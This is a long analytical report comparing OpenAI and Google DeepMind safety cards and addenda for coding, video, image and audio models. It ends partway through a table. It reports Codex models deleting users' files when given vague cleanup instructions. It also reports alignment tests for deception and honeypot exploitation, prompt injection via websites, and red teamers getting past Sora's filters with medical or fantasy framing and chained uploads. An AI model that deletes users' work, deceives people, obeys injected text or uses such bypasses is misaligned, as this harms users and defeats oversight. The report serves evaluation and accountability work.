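OpenAI reported that GPT-5-Codex showed "significant improvement" on hacking contests and simulated network attacks, so it couldn't rely on the model's similarity to GPT-5 to assess cybersecurity risk. The Safety Advisory Group still judged the model below High capability in cybersecurity, but OpenAI published no scores from these tests, so readers can't tell how close it came. The improvement shows that coding training can make a model better at hacking, which is a good reason to test this ability again in every coding variant.

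OpenAI didn't mention self-improvement in the addendum. It may have meant the GPT-5 verdict to apply to this model too, but self-improvement is an odd category to leave out for a model trained to do software engineers' work.

The sandbox also offered less protection than before. Codex could now run on a user's own computer, and users could approve commands to run outside the sandbox. In the cloud, network access was still off by default, but users could turn it on for particular websites or the whole internet. OpenAI added this option because users needed it for tasks such as installing missing software. The company acknowledged that prompt injections could now reach the model through websites and search results.

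The prompt injection score was 98%, the same as for codex-1. OpenAI described the test in the same words as in May, with the same two example attacks, and reported no separate result for malicious web pages. The equal score therefore doesn't mean the agent is as safe when it reads much more untrusted material.

OpenAI also overstated one result when it wrote that GPT-5-Codex did better than o3 on every baseline safety test. In OpenAI's own figures, o3 did slightly better on two. On sexual content involving minors, GPT-5-Codex avoided forbidden answers in 94.5% of cases and o3 in 95.7%. On jailbreaks seeking abuse, disinformation or hate, GPT-5-Codex scored 99.3% and o3 scored 99.5%.

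### GPT-5.2-Codex and the return to full testing

OpenAI published a document titled "System Card" for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later coding model, in November 2025. GPT-5.3-Codex also got a system card, according to a copy of OpenAI's safety page archived by ConductAtlas. GPT-5.2-Codex, released between the two, got an addendum with far more testing than the two earlier coding addenda.

The safety report for GPT-5.2, the parent model of GPT-5.2-Codex, also extended earlier documents. OpenAI published it on December 11, 2025, as an update to the GPT-5 card, and described the safeguards as largely the same as those in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards. A reader tracing the safeguards behind GPT-5.2-Codex may therefore need four documents.

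The GPT-5.2-Codex addendum includes a test for destructive actions. A vague instruction such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to delete work permanently, and OpenAI had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt such actions when a user had edited the same files. OpenAI trained the model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting changes, rewarded the model for leaving those changes alone, and then measured whether it preserved them. A sandbox can't prevent this damage because the agent needs permission to edit the files at risk.

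OpenAI gave less weight to conversation. The model resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI considered acceptable because it wouldn't put the model in a general chat product. That argument would no longer hold if OpenAI did so. OpenAI also listed training against prompt injection among the measures it would describe, but reported no test of that training.

OpenAI ran four biology tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. GPT-5.2-Codex got the best score so far on virology questions, did about as well as GPT-5.2 Thinking on unpublished protocols, and scored four percentage points below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing. OpenAI kept the High rating in biology.

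The cybersecurity verdict was harder to reach. OpenAI called GPT-5.2-Codex its most capable deployed model in this area and used three kinds of test:

- professional-level hacking contests, where it got OpenAI's best result so far
- finding and exploiting flaws in real web applications, where it did slightly better than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max
- attacks on simulated networks, where it completed eight of 11 scenarios, compared with seven for GPT-5.2 Thinking and nine for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

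OpenAI credited part of the improvement in the first two tests to compaction, which lets a model continue a long task after filling its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. Showing that coding training had taught the model no new facts about security would not have ruled out this improvement, because the gain comes from working for longer without losing track.

Irregular, an AI security company, also tested GPT-5.2-Codex. The model succeeded in 80% of attempts at finding and exploiting flaws, 79% at attacking simulated networks and 49% at evading detection. It solved none of the challenges in a separate test that required planning and carrying out a multi-stage attack.

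OpenAI decided that the model lacked the consistency required for a High rating. It considered strong results on all three of its own tests necessary for that rating but not sufficient, because the tests were easier than attacking a well-defended target. For example, the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice the attack. A scenario also counted as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so completing one is weak evidence of consistency.

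An attacker may not need a model that succeeds consistently if attempts are cheap. In Irregular's tests, finding and exploiting a flaw cost an average of $5.90 per success, including the cost of failed attempts. But failed attacks on a real company can alert its security staff, and the score of zero on multistage attacks is good evidence for OpenAI's verdict. OpenAI expected a model to reach High in cybersecurity soon, and by July 2026 it was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High.

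On self-improvement, GPT-5.2-Codex did about as well as GPT-5.2 Thinking overall. It matched that model at reproducing code changes by OpenAI staff and scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model at replicating AI research papers. OpenAI concluded that it was still below the level of a capable mid-career research engineer. For this model, OpenAI compared the two models in each tracked category instead of inferring their similarity from a general coding score.

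### An addendum for an update already in use

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, to improve its responses to people in distress. On October 27, it published an addendum on sensitive conversations. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported that responses falling short of its standards had decreased by 65% to 80%.

The addendum compares the new model with the version from August 15. OpenAI created new sets of test conversations for it rather than only repeating the GPT-5 tests. Users had the model for more than three weeks before the results were public, but it is unclear from the dates whether OpenAI ran the new tests before or after the update.

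This addendum also affected later releases. OpenAI had made tests for mental health and emotional reliance part of its standard review before launch by the time it published the GPT-5.1 addendum on November 12. The mental health tests include conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

For GPT-5.1, OpenAI also reported early measurements from real use, which it said can show how common a problem is and detect changes in how people use a model. The tests before launch use very long, difficult conversations that already contain bad answers from earlier models. A model could do poorly on them even if the problem were rare in practice, so neither kind of evidence can replace the other.

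### Addenda for new models

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was using addenda for what were in effect new models. The clearest example is OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on October 26, which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* presents it as a fast model with its own prices and a "significant step up" from GPT-5.6 Terra. This launch was unlike adding a voice or a browser to Astra. In July, GPT-5.6 Terra had shared a full system card with two other models.

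OpenAI repeated much of Astra's safety testing on Terra. The addendum covers refusals, teenage users, images, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health advice, factual errors and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). The alignment tests check whether Terra respects warnings, deceives users or, when a hacking problem is difficult, exploits a honeypot, which is a shortcut planted to tempt it. OpenAI's tests of Terra were much broader than its tests of codex-1.

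OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 30, 2026) covers the latest in a series of models for biology and drug research. The previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, was GPT-5.5 with further training. OpenAI published only its biology results, explaining that the model's other abilities were comparable to GPT-5.5's and that it had received the same safety training. OpenAI called the document for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 a system card, even though it openly relied on another card for most subjects.

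OpenAI's addendum for Rosalind-6 concentrates on biology and chemistry, where a specialized model is most likely to differ from a general one. It lists eight tests in these fields, including ones on laboratory troubleshooting, predictions about proteins, and how coronaviruses enter cells. It also has sections on cybersecurity and self-improvement.

GPT-6 Luna is a less clear case. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* presents the two as faster, cheaper models trained with methods similar to Astra's. Similar methods still produce different networks, so Astra's results can't simply be used in place of theirs. OpenAI then revised both models, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, published on October 7, 2026, covers much the same subjects as the Terra addendum, from jailbreaks to deception. The Luna addendum, which OpenAI labels an "October 29, 2026 Update", followed three weeks later. Judging by its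 name, it concerns another revision of an existing model.

OpenAI still writes full cards for some releases. Its next flagship models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, share the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers all three tracked categories and includes tests for Critical abilities in biology and cybersecurity.

A smaller model in the same family may well be weaker than the flagship, and if it is, the developer can safely give it the flagship's "below High" rating. But a lower price and higher speed are poor evidence that a model is weaker. OpenAI reported that Terra, at a medium setting, matched Astra on a test of professional computer work at a tenth of the price per token (a small piece of text that a model processes). A developer therefore needs to compare the two models on the dangerous ability itself before applying the flagship's rating to the smaller one.

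## Sora, Sora 2 and the Sora app (2024 to 2026)

OpenAI first showed its video generator, Sora, in February 2024. It released Sora that December as a separate model, so there was no parent model's system card to rely on. Sora 2 followed on September 30, 2025, along with a social app, and OpenAI carried over much of its safety work from earlier products. The app lasted less than seven months, but reporters and researchers tested it heavily in that time, so readers can compare what OpenAI wrote in the card with what happened afterwards.

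### The first Sora card

Sora could make a video of up to 20 seconds from a text description, a picture or another video. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes safeguards that came largely from DALL·E and ChatGPT, such as lists of blocked terms and a program that removes the names of public figures from prompts. Making a video took several seconds, during which OpenAI ran a GPT model adapted to detect deceptive content and material belonging to other people.

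Red teamers in nine countries tested Sora from September to December 2024 and examined more than 15,000 generated videos. They found that a medical or fantasy setting made it easier to get sexual content past the filters. They also repeatedly uploaded the most troubling video so far as the starting point for the next one, which produced forbidden videos that they couldn't get with a single prompt. OpenAI added safeguards in response.

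To protect children, OpenAI built a classifier to detect people under 18 in uploaded images. The company rejected any upload that showed a realistic child but allowed cartoons and drawings of children if they weren't sexual. OpenAI tested the classifier on 4,974 images.

| Kind of image | Images | Classified as a child | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.9% |
| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 97.4% |
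| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 | 99.3% |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | 69.2% |

In the card, OpenAI seems to have swapped the percentages for the two kinds of adult, so the ones above are calculated from its counts. The classifier's precision was only 81%, but 323 of the 366 images it wrongly blocked were drawings or other fictitious images of children. OpenAI acknowledged that such classifiers may underestimate the age of people from some racial groups, but it didn't break down the results by race.

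OpenAI also published scores for nudity and deceptive election content. Its nudity safeguards blocked 97.25% of forbidden samples at the prompt stage, and 97.59% when checks on the finished video were included. The test used around 200 samples, so the video checks caught about one more. The election filter had a recall of 98.23% and a precision of 88.80% on about 500 artificial prompts. OpenAI had also developed tests for violence and self-harm but published no results from them.

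### Catastrophic risk without a test

In December 2024 the Preparedness Framework still tracked persuasion, along with cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence of significant risk from Sora in the last three categories. It argued that these risks are tied to models that interact with computer systems, work with scientific knowledge or make autonomous decisions, none of which a video tool could do.

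This is convincing for cybersecurity and autonomy, because a model that only returns a video can't break into a server or copy itself to one. It is less convincing for weapons, because a video of a laboratory procedure could convey scientific knowledge even if the model doesn't understand it. OpenAI had asked red teamers to try to get weapons diagrams from DALL·E 3 the year before, but it reported no similar exercise for Sora.

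A better argument would have been that Sora was too inaccurate to teach anyone a laboratory technique. OpenAI admitted in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) that earlier video models "morph objects and deform reality" to satisfy a prompt. The argument would have needed rechecking for Sora 2, which OpenAI promoted for its more accurate physics.

OpenAI acknowledged that Sora could pose persuasion risks through impersonation, misinformation or social engineering. But it neither rated these risks nor reported a test of them, although it had measured the persuasiveness of GPT-4o's voice on thousands of people the same year. It listed safeguards, mainly blocks on public figures and provenance marks, and reasoned that a video's persuasiveness may depend on whether viewers know it is artificial. This is plausible and would be easy to test by showing one group a video with a watermark and another group the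 same video without it.

### What the Sora 2 card took over

In the six-page *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the safety stack built on lessons from the first Sora and included protections developed for DALL·E and GPT-4o's image generator. For example, the reasoning model that checks finished videos matches the description of the one that checked GPT-4o's images.

| Subject | Sora, December 2024 | Sora 2, September 2025 |
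|---|---|---|
| Minimum age of users | 18 | 13 |
| Sound | None | Speech, music and sound effects |
| Outside red teaming | Nine countries, more than 15,000 videos | Described without numbers |
| Forbidden content | Scores for nudity and election deception | Scores in six categories |
| Sexual images of children | Safeguards described, under-18 classifier tested | Summary, with a reference to the first card |
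| Copyright | Rules, a filter and prompt rewriting | Not mentioned |
| Catastrophic risk | Argument for three categories; persuasion a possible risk | Not mentioned |

Referring back to the earlier system card for child safety avoided repetition, and some of the safeguards it covers hardly depend on the video model. A program that compares uploads with known abuse images works the same way with any generator. The under-18 classifier is different because OpenAI changed what happens when it detects a child. The first Sora rejected the upload. Sora 2 let teenagers put themselves in videos, and OpenAI applied stricter filters to any video made from an image of someone who seemed to be a minor. Even if the classifier was as accurate as before, safety now depended on those filters, and OpenAI published no score for them.

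A filter's score may not carry over when a developer adapts the filter. OpenAI adapted its under-18 classifier for GPT-4o's image generator, and the new version was much worse than the original at recognizing realistic adults.

By the time of Sora 2, OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, the only category in which it had seen a possible risk from Sora. It could have repeated its cybersecurity argument in a sentence, but it would have needed a new argument for biology because Sora 2's videos were more realistic and could include spoken explanations. The red teamers did examine "wrongdoing", a category that may have included weapons, but OpenAI published scores for only six categories, and this wasn't one of them.

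### What the percentages measure

OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from red teamers who were trying to get forbidden videos. It ran them through a version of Sora 2 trained not to refuse, then graded the resulting videos. It then ran the product's filters on the videos' frames, captions and speech transcripts. The measure not_unsafe is the share of forbidden videos that the filters caught, and not_overrefuse is the share of acceptable videos that they let through.

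| Category | not_unsafe | not_overrefuse |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Adult sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Adult sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

Using a model that doesn't refuse is a good way to test a filter, because if the model or the prompt check had stopped most of the requests first, few forbidden videos would have been left for the filter to find. But the scores then describe only the output filter, not the product's other safeguards. The filter missed 4.9% of forbidden violent videos. The product should have let through a smaller share of violent requests, because it also checked prompts. How much smaller depends on whether the two checks missed the same requests,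 which could happen because a cleverly worded prompt might well lead to a video that is also hard to classify.

Even a filter this good misses many videos in a popular product. If 10,000 attempts at gory videos got past the prompt check, about 490 would also get past the output filter.

Sora 2's scores also can't be compared with those for GPT-4o's image generator, although OpenAI used the same names for them. The GPT-4o scores included credit for harmless images, whereas the Sora 2 scores counted only forbidden videos. Sora 2's filters checked sound using a transcript, so they could miss screams and gunshots, as could those in GPT-4o's voice mode.

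### Which risks of the app did OpenAI measure?

The Sora app was a social network built around the Sora 2 model. Users could scroll through a feed of short videos, alter each other's videos, comment and send messages. They could also record themselves once, to verify their identity and capture their face and voice, and then let friends put them in videos. OpenAI called this feature cameos and later renamed it characters. Users could decide who had access to their likeness, and could see and delete any video made with it, including unpublished drafts.

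OpenAI described safeguards for the app in the card and in two posts published the same day, *Sora 2 is here* and *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025).

| Risk | Main safeguards | Score in the card |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual videos of a real person | Extra filters | 98.40% caught |
| Using someone's likeness without consent | Identity check, permissions, blocks on real people | None |
| Videos of public figures | Blocked unless the person takes part | None |
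| Abusive comments, messages and bullying | Filters, user reports, human moderators | None |
| Unsuitable videos in the feed | Stricter filters than for private videos | None |
| Adults contacting teenagers | Limits on messages and recommendations, parental controls | None |
| Compulsive scrolling | Limits for teenagers, polls about wellbeing | None |

OpenAI published a score for only one of these risks, and that score is for a filter on the model's output. Some of the other risks were easy to test before launch. For example, testers could have tried to register with a recording of someone else and counted how often they succeeded.

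Compulsive scrolling is harder to study in advance because it develops over weeks or months, and OpenAI had given the app to its whole staff only a week before launch. The company planned to ask users about their wellbeing periodically. Sam Altman, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Sora and The Big Bright Screen Slop Machine*, said that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that Sora had made their lives better. If they didn't, and OpenAI couldn't fix the problem, it would discontinue the service. Mowshowitz expected the company to drop such checks quietly. OpenAI's safety posts from the launch and from March 2026 contain no results from these checks.

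### Copyrighted characters

OpenAI launched Sora 2 with a policy of allowing copyrighted characters unless the owner objected, as Jackson reported in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* (2025). According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz, a studio couldn't opt out all its work at once. Within hours, users were making videos of SpongeBob as a Nazi and Pikachu as a criminal, according to 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*.

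The policy lasted three days. On October 3, Altman announced in *Sora update #1* that owners would get more detailed control over their characters, similar to the consent rule for people's likenesses. They would be able to specify how Sora could use a character, or forbid its use.

OpenAI didn't mention copyright in the Sora 2 card, though it could hardly have overlooked the subject. It had discussed the launch policy with talent agencies beforehand, and in the first Sora card it described filtering third-party content and rewriting prompts that named living artists. Sora 2 didn't keep these protections for at least some well-known characters.

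### Dead public figures

In the card, OpenAI wrote that Sora 2 wouldn't make videos of public figures from text and would block depictions of real people who hadn't consented. OpenAI listed no exception for the dead, but Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, found one when it tried the app. Sora wouldn't depict Donald Trump or the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, but it made videos of historical figures and celebrities. Videos of Martin Luther King Jr., John F. Kennedy and the late comedian Norm Macdonald were circulating.

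King's daughter Bernice objected to the videos of her father, and on October 16 OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused them. OpenAI still saw free-speech reasons for depicting historical figures but agreed that families should have the final say, and it let estates ask that Sora not use a person's likeness. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (2025) that it was unclear who counted as a historical figure and whether each family would have to ask separately. By February 2026, OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) listed some depictions of dead public figures as content the company could remove from the feed.

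OpenAI had foreseen the misuse of likenesses in general but not this case, or at least it had not told readers about it. Its consent rule did not cover people who can't give consent. Red teamers tested likeness rules before the launch and may have noticed the gap, but the card includes no findings from those tests.

### False news and lost watermarks

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested Sora on 20 false claims that had spread online in the previous weeks (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora*). Two analysts typed each claim into the app as a plain statement, and if Sora refused, they tried up to two other wordings. They left out claims about named officials because OpenAI had said it would block those.

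Sora made a video for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them at the first attempt. Most looked like news broadcasts. One showed a Coca-Cola spokesperson withdrawing from a Super Bowl sponsorship that the company didn't have. The analysts also got a likeness of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by asking for "Ukraine's wartime chief", but that prompt no longer worked five days later.

Twenty claims is a small sample, and the result doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's score of 95.52% for political persuasion. OpenAI counted only videos it had judged forbidden, and it may not have put an invented report about an airline passenger in that category.

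The first Sora had a filter meant to stop deceptive videos of election fraud, and OpenAI reported that it caught 98% of them. But Rubinson and Chomnalez got videos from Sora 2 for all three claims they tried about fraud in Moldova's election, including one of an official destroying ballots. OpenAI didn't mention an election filter in the Sora 2 card, so it may have dropped the filter, or the filter may have missed these videos.

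In the system card, OpenAI listed misleading videos among the new risks and acknowledged that classifiers can't easily detect deception that depends on context. For example, a video of a protest becomes deceptive only when someone gives it a false caption. For these cases, OpenAI relied on provenance measures: a moving watermark, C2PA metadata and internal tools for tracing a video back to Sora.

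About a week after the launch, 404 Media tried three websites that remove the watermark, and each took only seconds. Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, called this "predictable" because the same thing had happened to earlier generators. Rachel Tobac, who runs a security company, had also seen tools that destroy the metadata. Both still thought watermarks were worth using.

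Metadata also depends on the websites where people share videos. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight social platforms, and all eight removed the marker, according to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was artificial, in a description that viewers had to open. Labeling had improved by March 2026, when Indicator found that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labeled everything it tested from OpenAI's models, though other platforms still had large gaps, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*.

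OpenAI had promised to include the metadata in every Sora video, but one user reported in *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* that it was present only in videos downloaded without the visible watermark.

Losing the watermark matters because people and programs rely on it. In a NewsGuard test, three chatbots usually recognized watermarked Sora videos as artificial, but when the watermark was removed, Grok missed 95% of the videos, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%, as The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*. But three fake videos of police pepper-spraying protesters got millions of views in October 2025, and many viewers apparently took them for real even though they still had the Sora watermark.

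OpenAI had therefore identified the risk of deception correctly but hadn't reported any test of the safeguard it relied on most. It could have cropped, compressed and re-uploaded a few hundred videos before launch and published how many kept their marks.

### Violent and hateful videos

From mid-October, an account on X posted dozens of AI-generated videos of women and girls being strangled, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled*. *The Repost #07* (2025), a newsletter from the Australian university RMIT, reports that researchers told the Guardian they could get videos of mass shootings and bomb scares, and that a civil rights group documented racist, homophobic and misogynistic videos.

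OpenAI had anticipated this problem best. It had tested its filters on violence and hate and had warned that some harmful videos would get through. A few dozen violent videos are consistent with a filter that misses one in 20, but they don't establish whether the true miss rate was higher. Still, many of the strangulation videos showed a "teenage girl", and OpenAI had promised in the card to be especially strict with content involving minors. The civil rights group also criticized OpenAI's rules for having no explicit ban on targeted hate. Testing a filter against the developer's rules can't reveal gaps in those rules.

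In November, the advocacy group Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2 (Ortutay and O'Brien, *OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market*, 2025), but OpenAI kept it available.

### The March 2026 update and the closure

At launch, OpenAI restricted uploads of realistic pictures of people. On March 23, 2026, it announced in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) that users could turn photos of family and friends into videos. They only had to attest that the people shown had consented. OpenAI promised stricter filters than for characters, still stricter ones for pictures of children, and a watermark on every such video when shared.

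This was weaker than the consent process OpenAI had designed for characters, in which the person shown made the recording and could withdraw permission. OpenAI now relied on the uploader's claim that the people in a photo had consented, and those people might never learn that the video existed. The update also let users start from pictures of children, which the first Sora had rejected outright.

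OpenAI had written in the card that specific safeguards might change, but it published no test results for the new feature and had not revised the card by March. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* also pointed out that the post offered no outside evaluation. An addendum would have suited this change because the feature altered who could appear in a video and on whose authority. The most useful new figure would have been how often the stricter filters stopped sexual or humiliating videos made from a photo.

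OpenAI also wrote in the post that "many outputs" had a visible watermark, whereas in September it had promised one on all outputs.

The next day, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app was using a lot of computing power, and the research team would work on simulating the physical world for robots, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI also dropped plans to put video generation in ChatGPT and wound down a $1 billion deal with Disney, as Field reported in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (2026). Campaigners had criticized Sora's deepfakes for months, but OpenAI didn't give safety as a reason. Altman had wanted users to judge the app over six months, and the announcement came six days before that period ended.

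The website and app closed on April 26. Outside developers could keep using the model through OpenAI's API until September 24, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. In the card, OpenAI had promised watermarks and metadata only for its own products, so the published safety commitments covered less in those last five months than they had at launch.

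## Google DeepMind's cards for video, image and audio models (2024 to 2026)

Google DeepMind's video generator, Veo, and its image generator, Imagen, are separate models, as Sora was at OpenAI, so they have no parent language model whose card Google could cite. Its other media generators are variants of Gemini, Google's family of language models, that generate images or speech. For these variants, Google usually writes only part of the card and refers readers to other Gemini models for the rest.

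| Model | Card date | What Google reported about safety | Outside safety testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 2 | April 11, 2025 | Low rates of forbidden content, low severe risks, poor deepfakes | Independent experts |
| Veo 3 | May 23, 2025 | Bias toward lighter skin, little sign of severe risks, poor deepfakes | External red teams |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | November 20, 2025 | Types of test, without results | None mentioned |
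| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | February 26, 2026 | Types of test, without results | None mentioned |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (voice) | March 26, 2026 | Types of test, without results | None mentioned |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | April 8, 2026 | No less safe than Veo 3.1 | None mentioned |
| Gemini Omni Flash (video) | May 2026 | Types of test, without results | None mentioned |
| Gemini 3.5 Audio | August 26, 2026 | Types of test, without results | None mentioned |

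None of these cards contains a safety score, although half of them include exact scores for quality.

Google announced Veo 2 in December 2024, about four months before the date on its card. Later cards came out sooner after the announcement. *Nano Banana 2* (Raisinghani, 2026) announced Gemini 3.1 Flash Image on the date of its card. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) introduced the newest video model, with 15-second clips and a 30% lower price, on November 5, which is also the date of its card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated list, also has autumn 2026 entries for the image model Nano Banana 2.1 (October 6) and for Gemini 3.8 Audio (September 24), a single card that covers four speech models.

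Google DeepMind published its *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) on May 20, five weeks before *Imagen 4 is now available in the Gemini API* (Fortin, Vernade and Odoom, 2025) announced a paid preview for developers.

### Veo

Google DeepMind's *Veo 2 Model Card* (2025) is five pages long, including the cover. Google reported finding low risks for self-replication, tool use, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. It presented this as a test result, whereas OpenAI had dismissed most of these risks for Sora by argument. But Google didn't describe the tests, so it's unclear how it tested a video generator for self-replication.

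Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) changed the wording slightly, reporting "little evidence" of the first three risks and "limited domain specific capability" for CBRNE. Because the Veo 2 finding is about risk and the Veo 3 finding is about ability, comparing them doesn't show whether the newer model was better at explaining something dangerous. Neither card mentions the Frontier Safety Framework or its Critical Capability Levels.

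The Veo 2 and Veo 3 cards contain the same sentence on deepfakes, apart from the model's name. Google found that Veo could make deepfakes, but that they were "of worse quality than those made by dedicated deepfake tools". It added that SynthID watermarks could partly reduce the problem. Unlike Veo 2, Veo 3 could generate speech, including for deepfakes. Google may have repeated the test and got the same result, but it didn't describe a comparison with dedicated tools for either model.

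Google's reporting on forbidden content was vaguer for Veo 3 than for Veo 2. For Veo 2, it reported "low violation rates" with filters on both prompts and finished videos, a result that covers the whole safety stack. For Veo 3, it said that testing had uncovered policy violations and potential abuse, and that it had fixed specific issues before launch. It also said that Veo 3 tended to show people with lighter skin when the prompt didn't mention race. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published percentages for the same kind of bias in GPT-4o's images.

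Google divides content risks into deliberate misuse and failures on innocent requests. In a longer safety document on Veo, it illustrates the second with a user who asks for "a video of a civil conflict" and gets extreme gore. A filter that checks only for suspicious prompts would miss this because the prompt is harmless.

Independent experts evaluated Veo 2. The Veo 3 card doesn't list an evaluation by independent experts, but it does list both internal and external red teams. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Tech Report* describes the external red teamers as "recruited participants". According to the report, a group outside the development team also ran tests with prompts that it kept from the developers. This precaution is useful because a model can do well on a test by training on the questions.

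By 2026, Google was treating a new Veo version much as it treated Gemini variants. The safety section of Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite Model Card* (2026) is two sentences long. One refers to the Veo 3 card for the approach to testing, and the other reports no "safety regression" compared with Veo 3.1. How much that shows about Lite's safety depends on Veo 3.1's own results. Google's list has no separate card for Veo 3.1, though Google updated the Veo 3 card in January 2026 and may have covered the model there.

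The card compares Veo 3.1 Lite's quality with that of Veo 3.1 Fast. Raters preferred Lite's videos for 54.6% of 1,000 text prompts and 47.2% of 646 prompts that included an image. The card's reference model is therefore Veo 3 for architecture and testing approach, Veo 3.1 for safety and Veo 3.1 Fast for quality.

The Frontier Safety Framework had covered harmful manipulation since September 2025. A model that generates realistic videos with speech is an obvious one to assess for this risk, but the Veo 3.1 Lite card mentions neither the risk nor the framework.

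### Gemini variants that draw

Gemini 2.5 Flash Image shares a card with its parent model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Gemini 3 Pro Image, released in November 2025, has its own.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) gives quality scores on 16 kinds of task, each with a margin of error. People compared pictures from two models side by side and chose the better one, and Google converted their choices into Elo ratings. In text rendering, Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 1198 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 997. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means people would prefer the newer model's picture in about 76% of comparisons.

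Some of these scores also matter for safety, especially those for diagrams, which OpenAI had worried could help people make weapons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) reports that the model scored 1074 for factual infographics, and 1114 when it could think first and search for text and images. Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 1102 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 881. With thinking and search, the cheaper 3.1 Flash model had thus caught up with the larger Pro model on infographics.

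Google did not report testing such diagrams on dangerous subjects. It listed weaknesses that would limit their use, including blurry small text, confusion between left and right, and factual errors. Google did not use these weaknesses in an argument about weapons, though they could have supported one.

The two Veo cards from 2025 discuss deepfakes and watermarks, and the Veo 3 card reports a racial bias. The cards for Gemini 3 Pro Image and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image mention none of these. Instead, each lists six kinds of content that Google's standard policies forbid, such as hate speech and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. The list would apply equally to a chatbot and has no entry for deceptive pictures, though Google's separate rules for users forbid misinformation and misrepresentation.

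### How the variants inherit their verdicts

Each of the four cards for Gemini 3 variants has a section on the Frontier Safety Framework that relies on tests of another model, though Google's reasons for this differ between cards.

| Variant | Google built it on | Google tested | Words that link the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | "likely to perform similarly to Gemini 3.1 Pro" |
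| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think mode | "less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro" |
| Gemini 3.5 Audio | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash | No "meaningful new T/CCL-relevant capabilities or material increases in performance" |

For Gemini 3 Pro Image, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached no critical level, but Google drew no conclusion about the image model itself. It presumably expected readers to infer that the image model had not reached one either.

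In the other three cards, Google argues that its most generally capable model tested below every critical level, so a model no stronger is below them too. This reasoning works well for an ability that both models have, such as finding software flaws. The tested model doesn't need to be the variant's parent, and a stronger model is a better choice because it leaves more margin. For the same reason, calling the variant "less capable" supports the conclusion better than calling it "similarly" capable, which would leave no margin if Gemini 3.1 Pro were just below a level.

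Relying on Gemini 3.1 Pro's test results works less well for models that draw or speak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro writes text. Its results on written tests can't set an upper limit on how misleading a photograph or how persuasive a voice could be. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* shows what the framework's tests are for. The cybersecurity section, for example, covers how far a model could cut the cost of a serious attack. Pictures matter much less to that risk than to manipulation.

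The wording for Gemini 3.5 Audio closely follows the framework's rule on when a later version needs a new assessment, so Google gave its reason for not running one, which OpenAI hadn't done for GPT-4o's image generator. Google also wrote that the two tested models had reached no Tracked or Critical level, but its conclusion about the audio models covers only Critical levels. Leaving out the Tracked levels is unlikely to matter for these products, which translate and transcribe speech.

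### Tracing one card: Gemini 3.1 Flash Image

Google published this card on February 26, 2026, and built the model on Gemini 3 Flash. The safety claims lead to several places.

| Claim or subject | Source Google gives | What is there |
|---|---|---|
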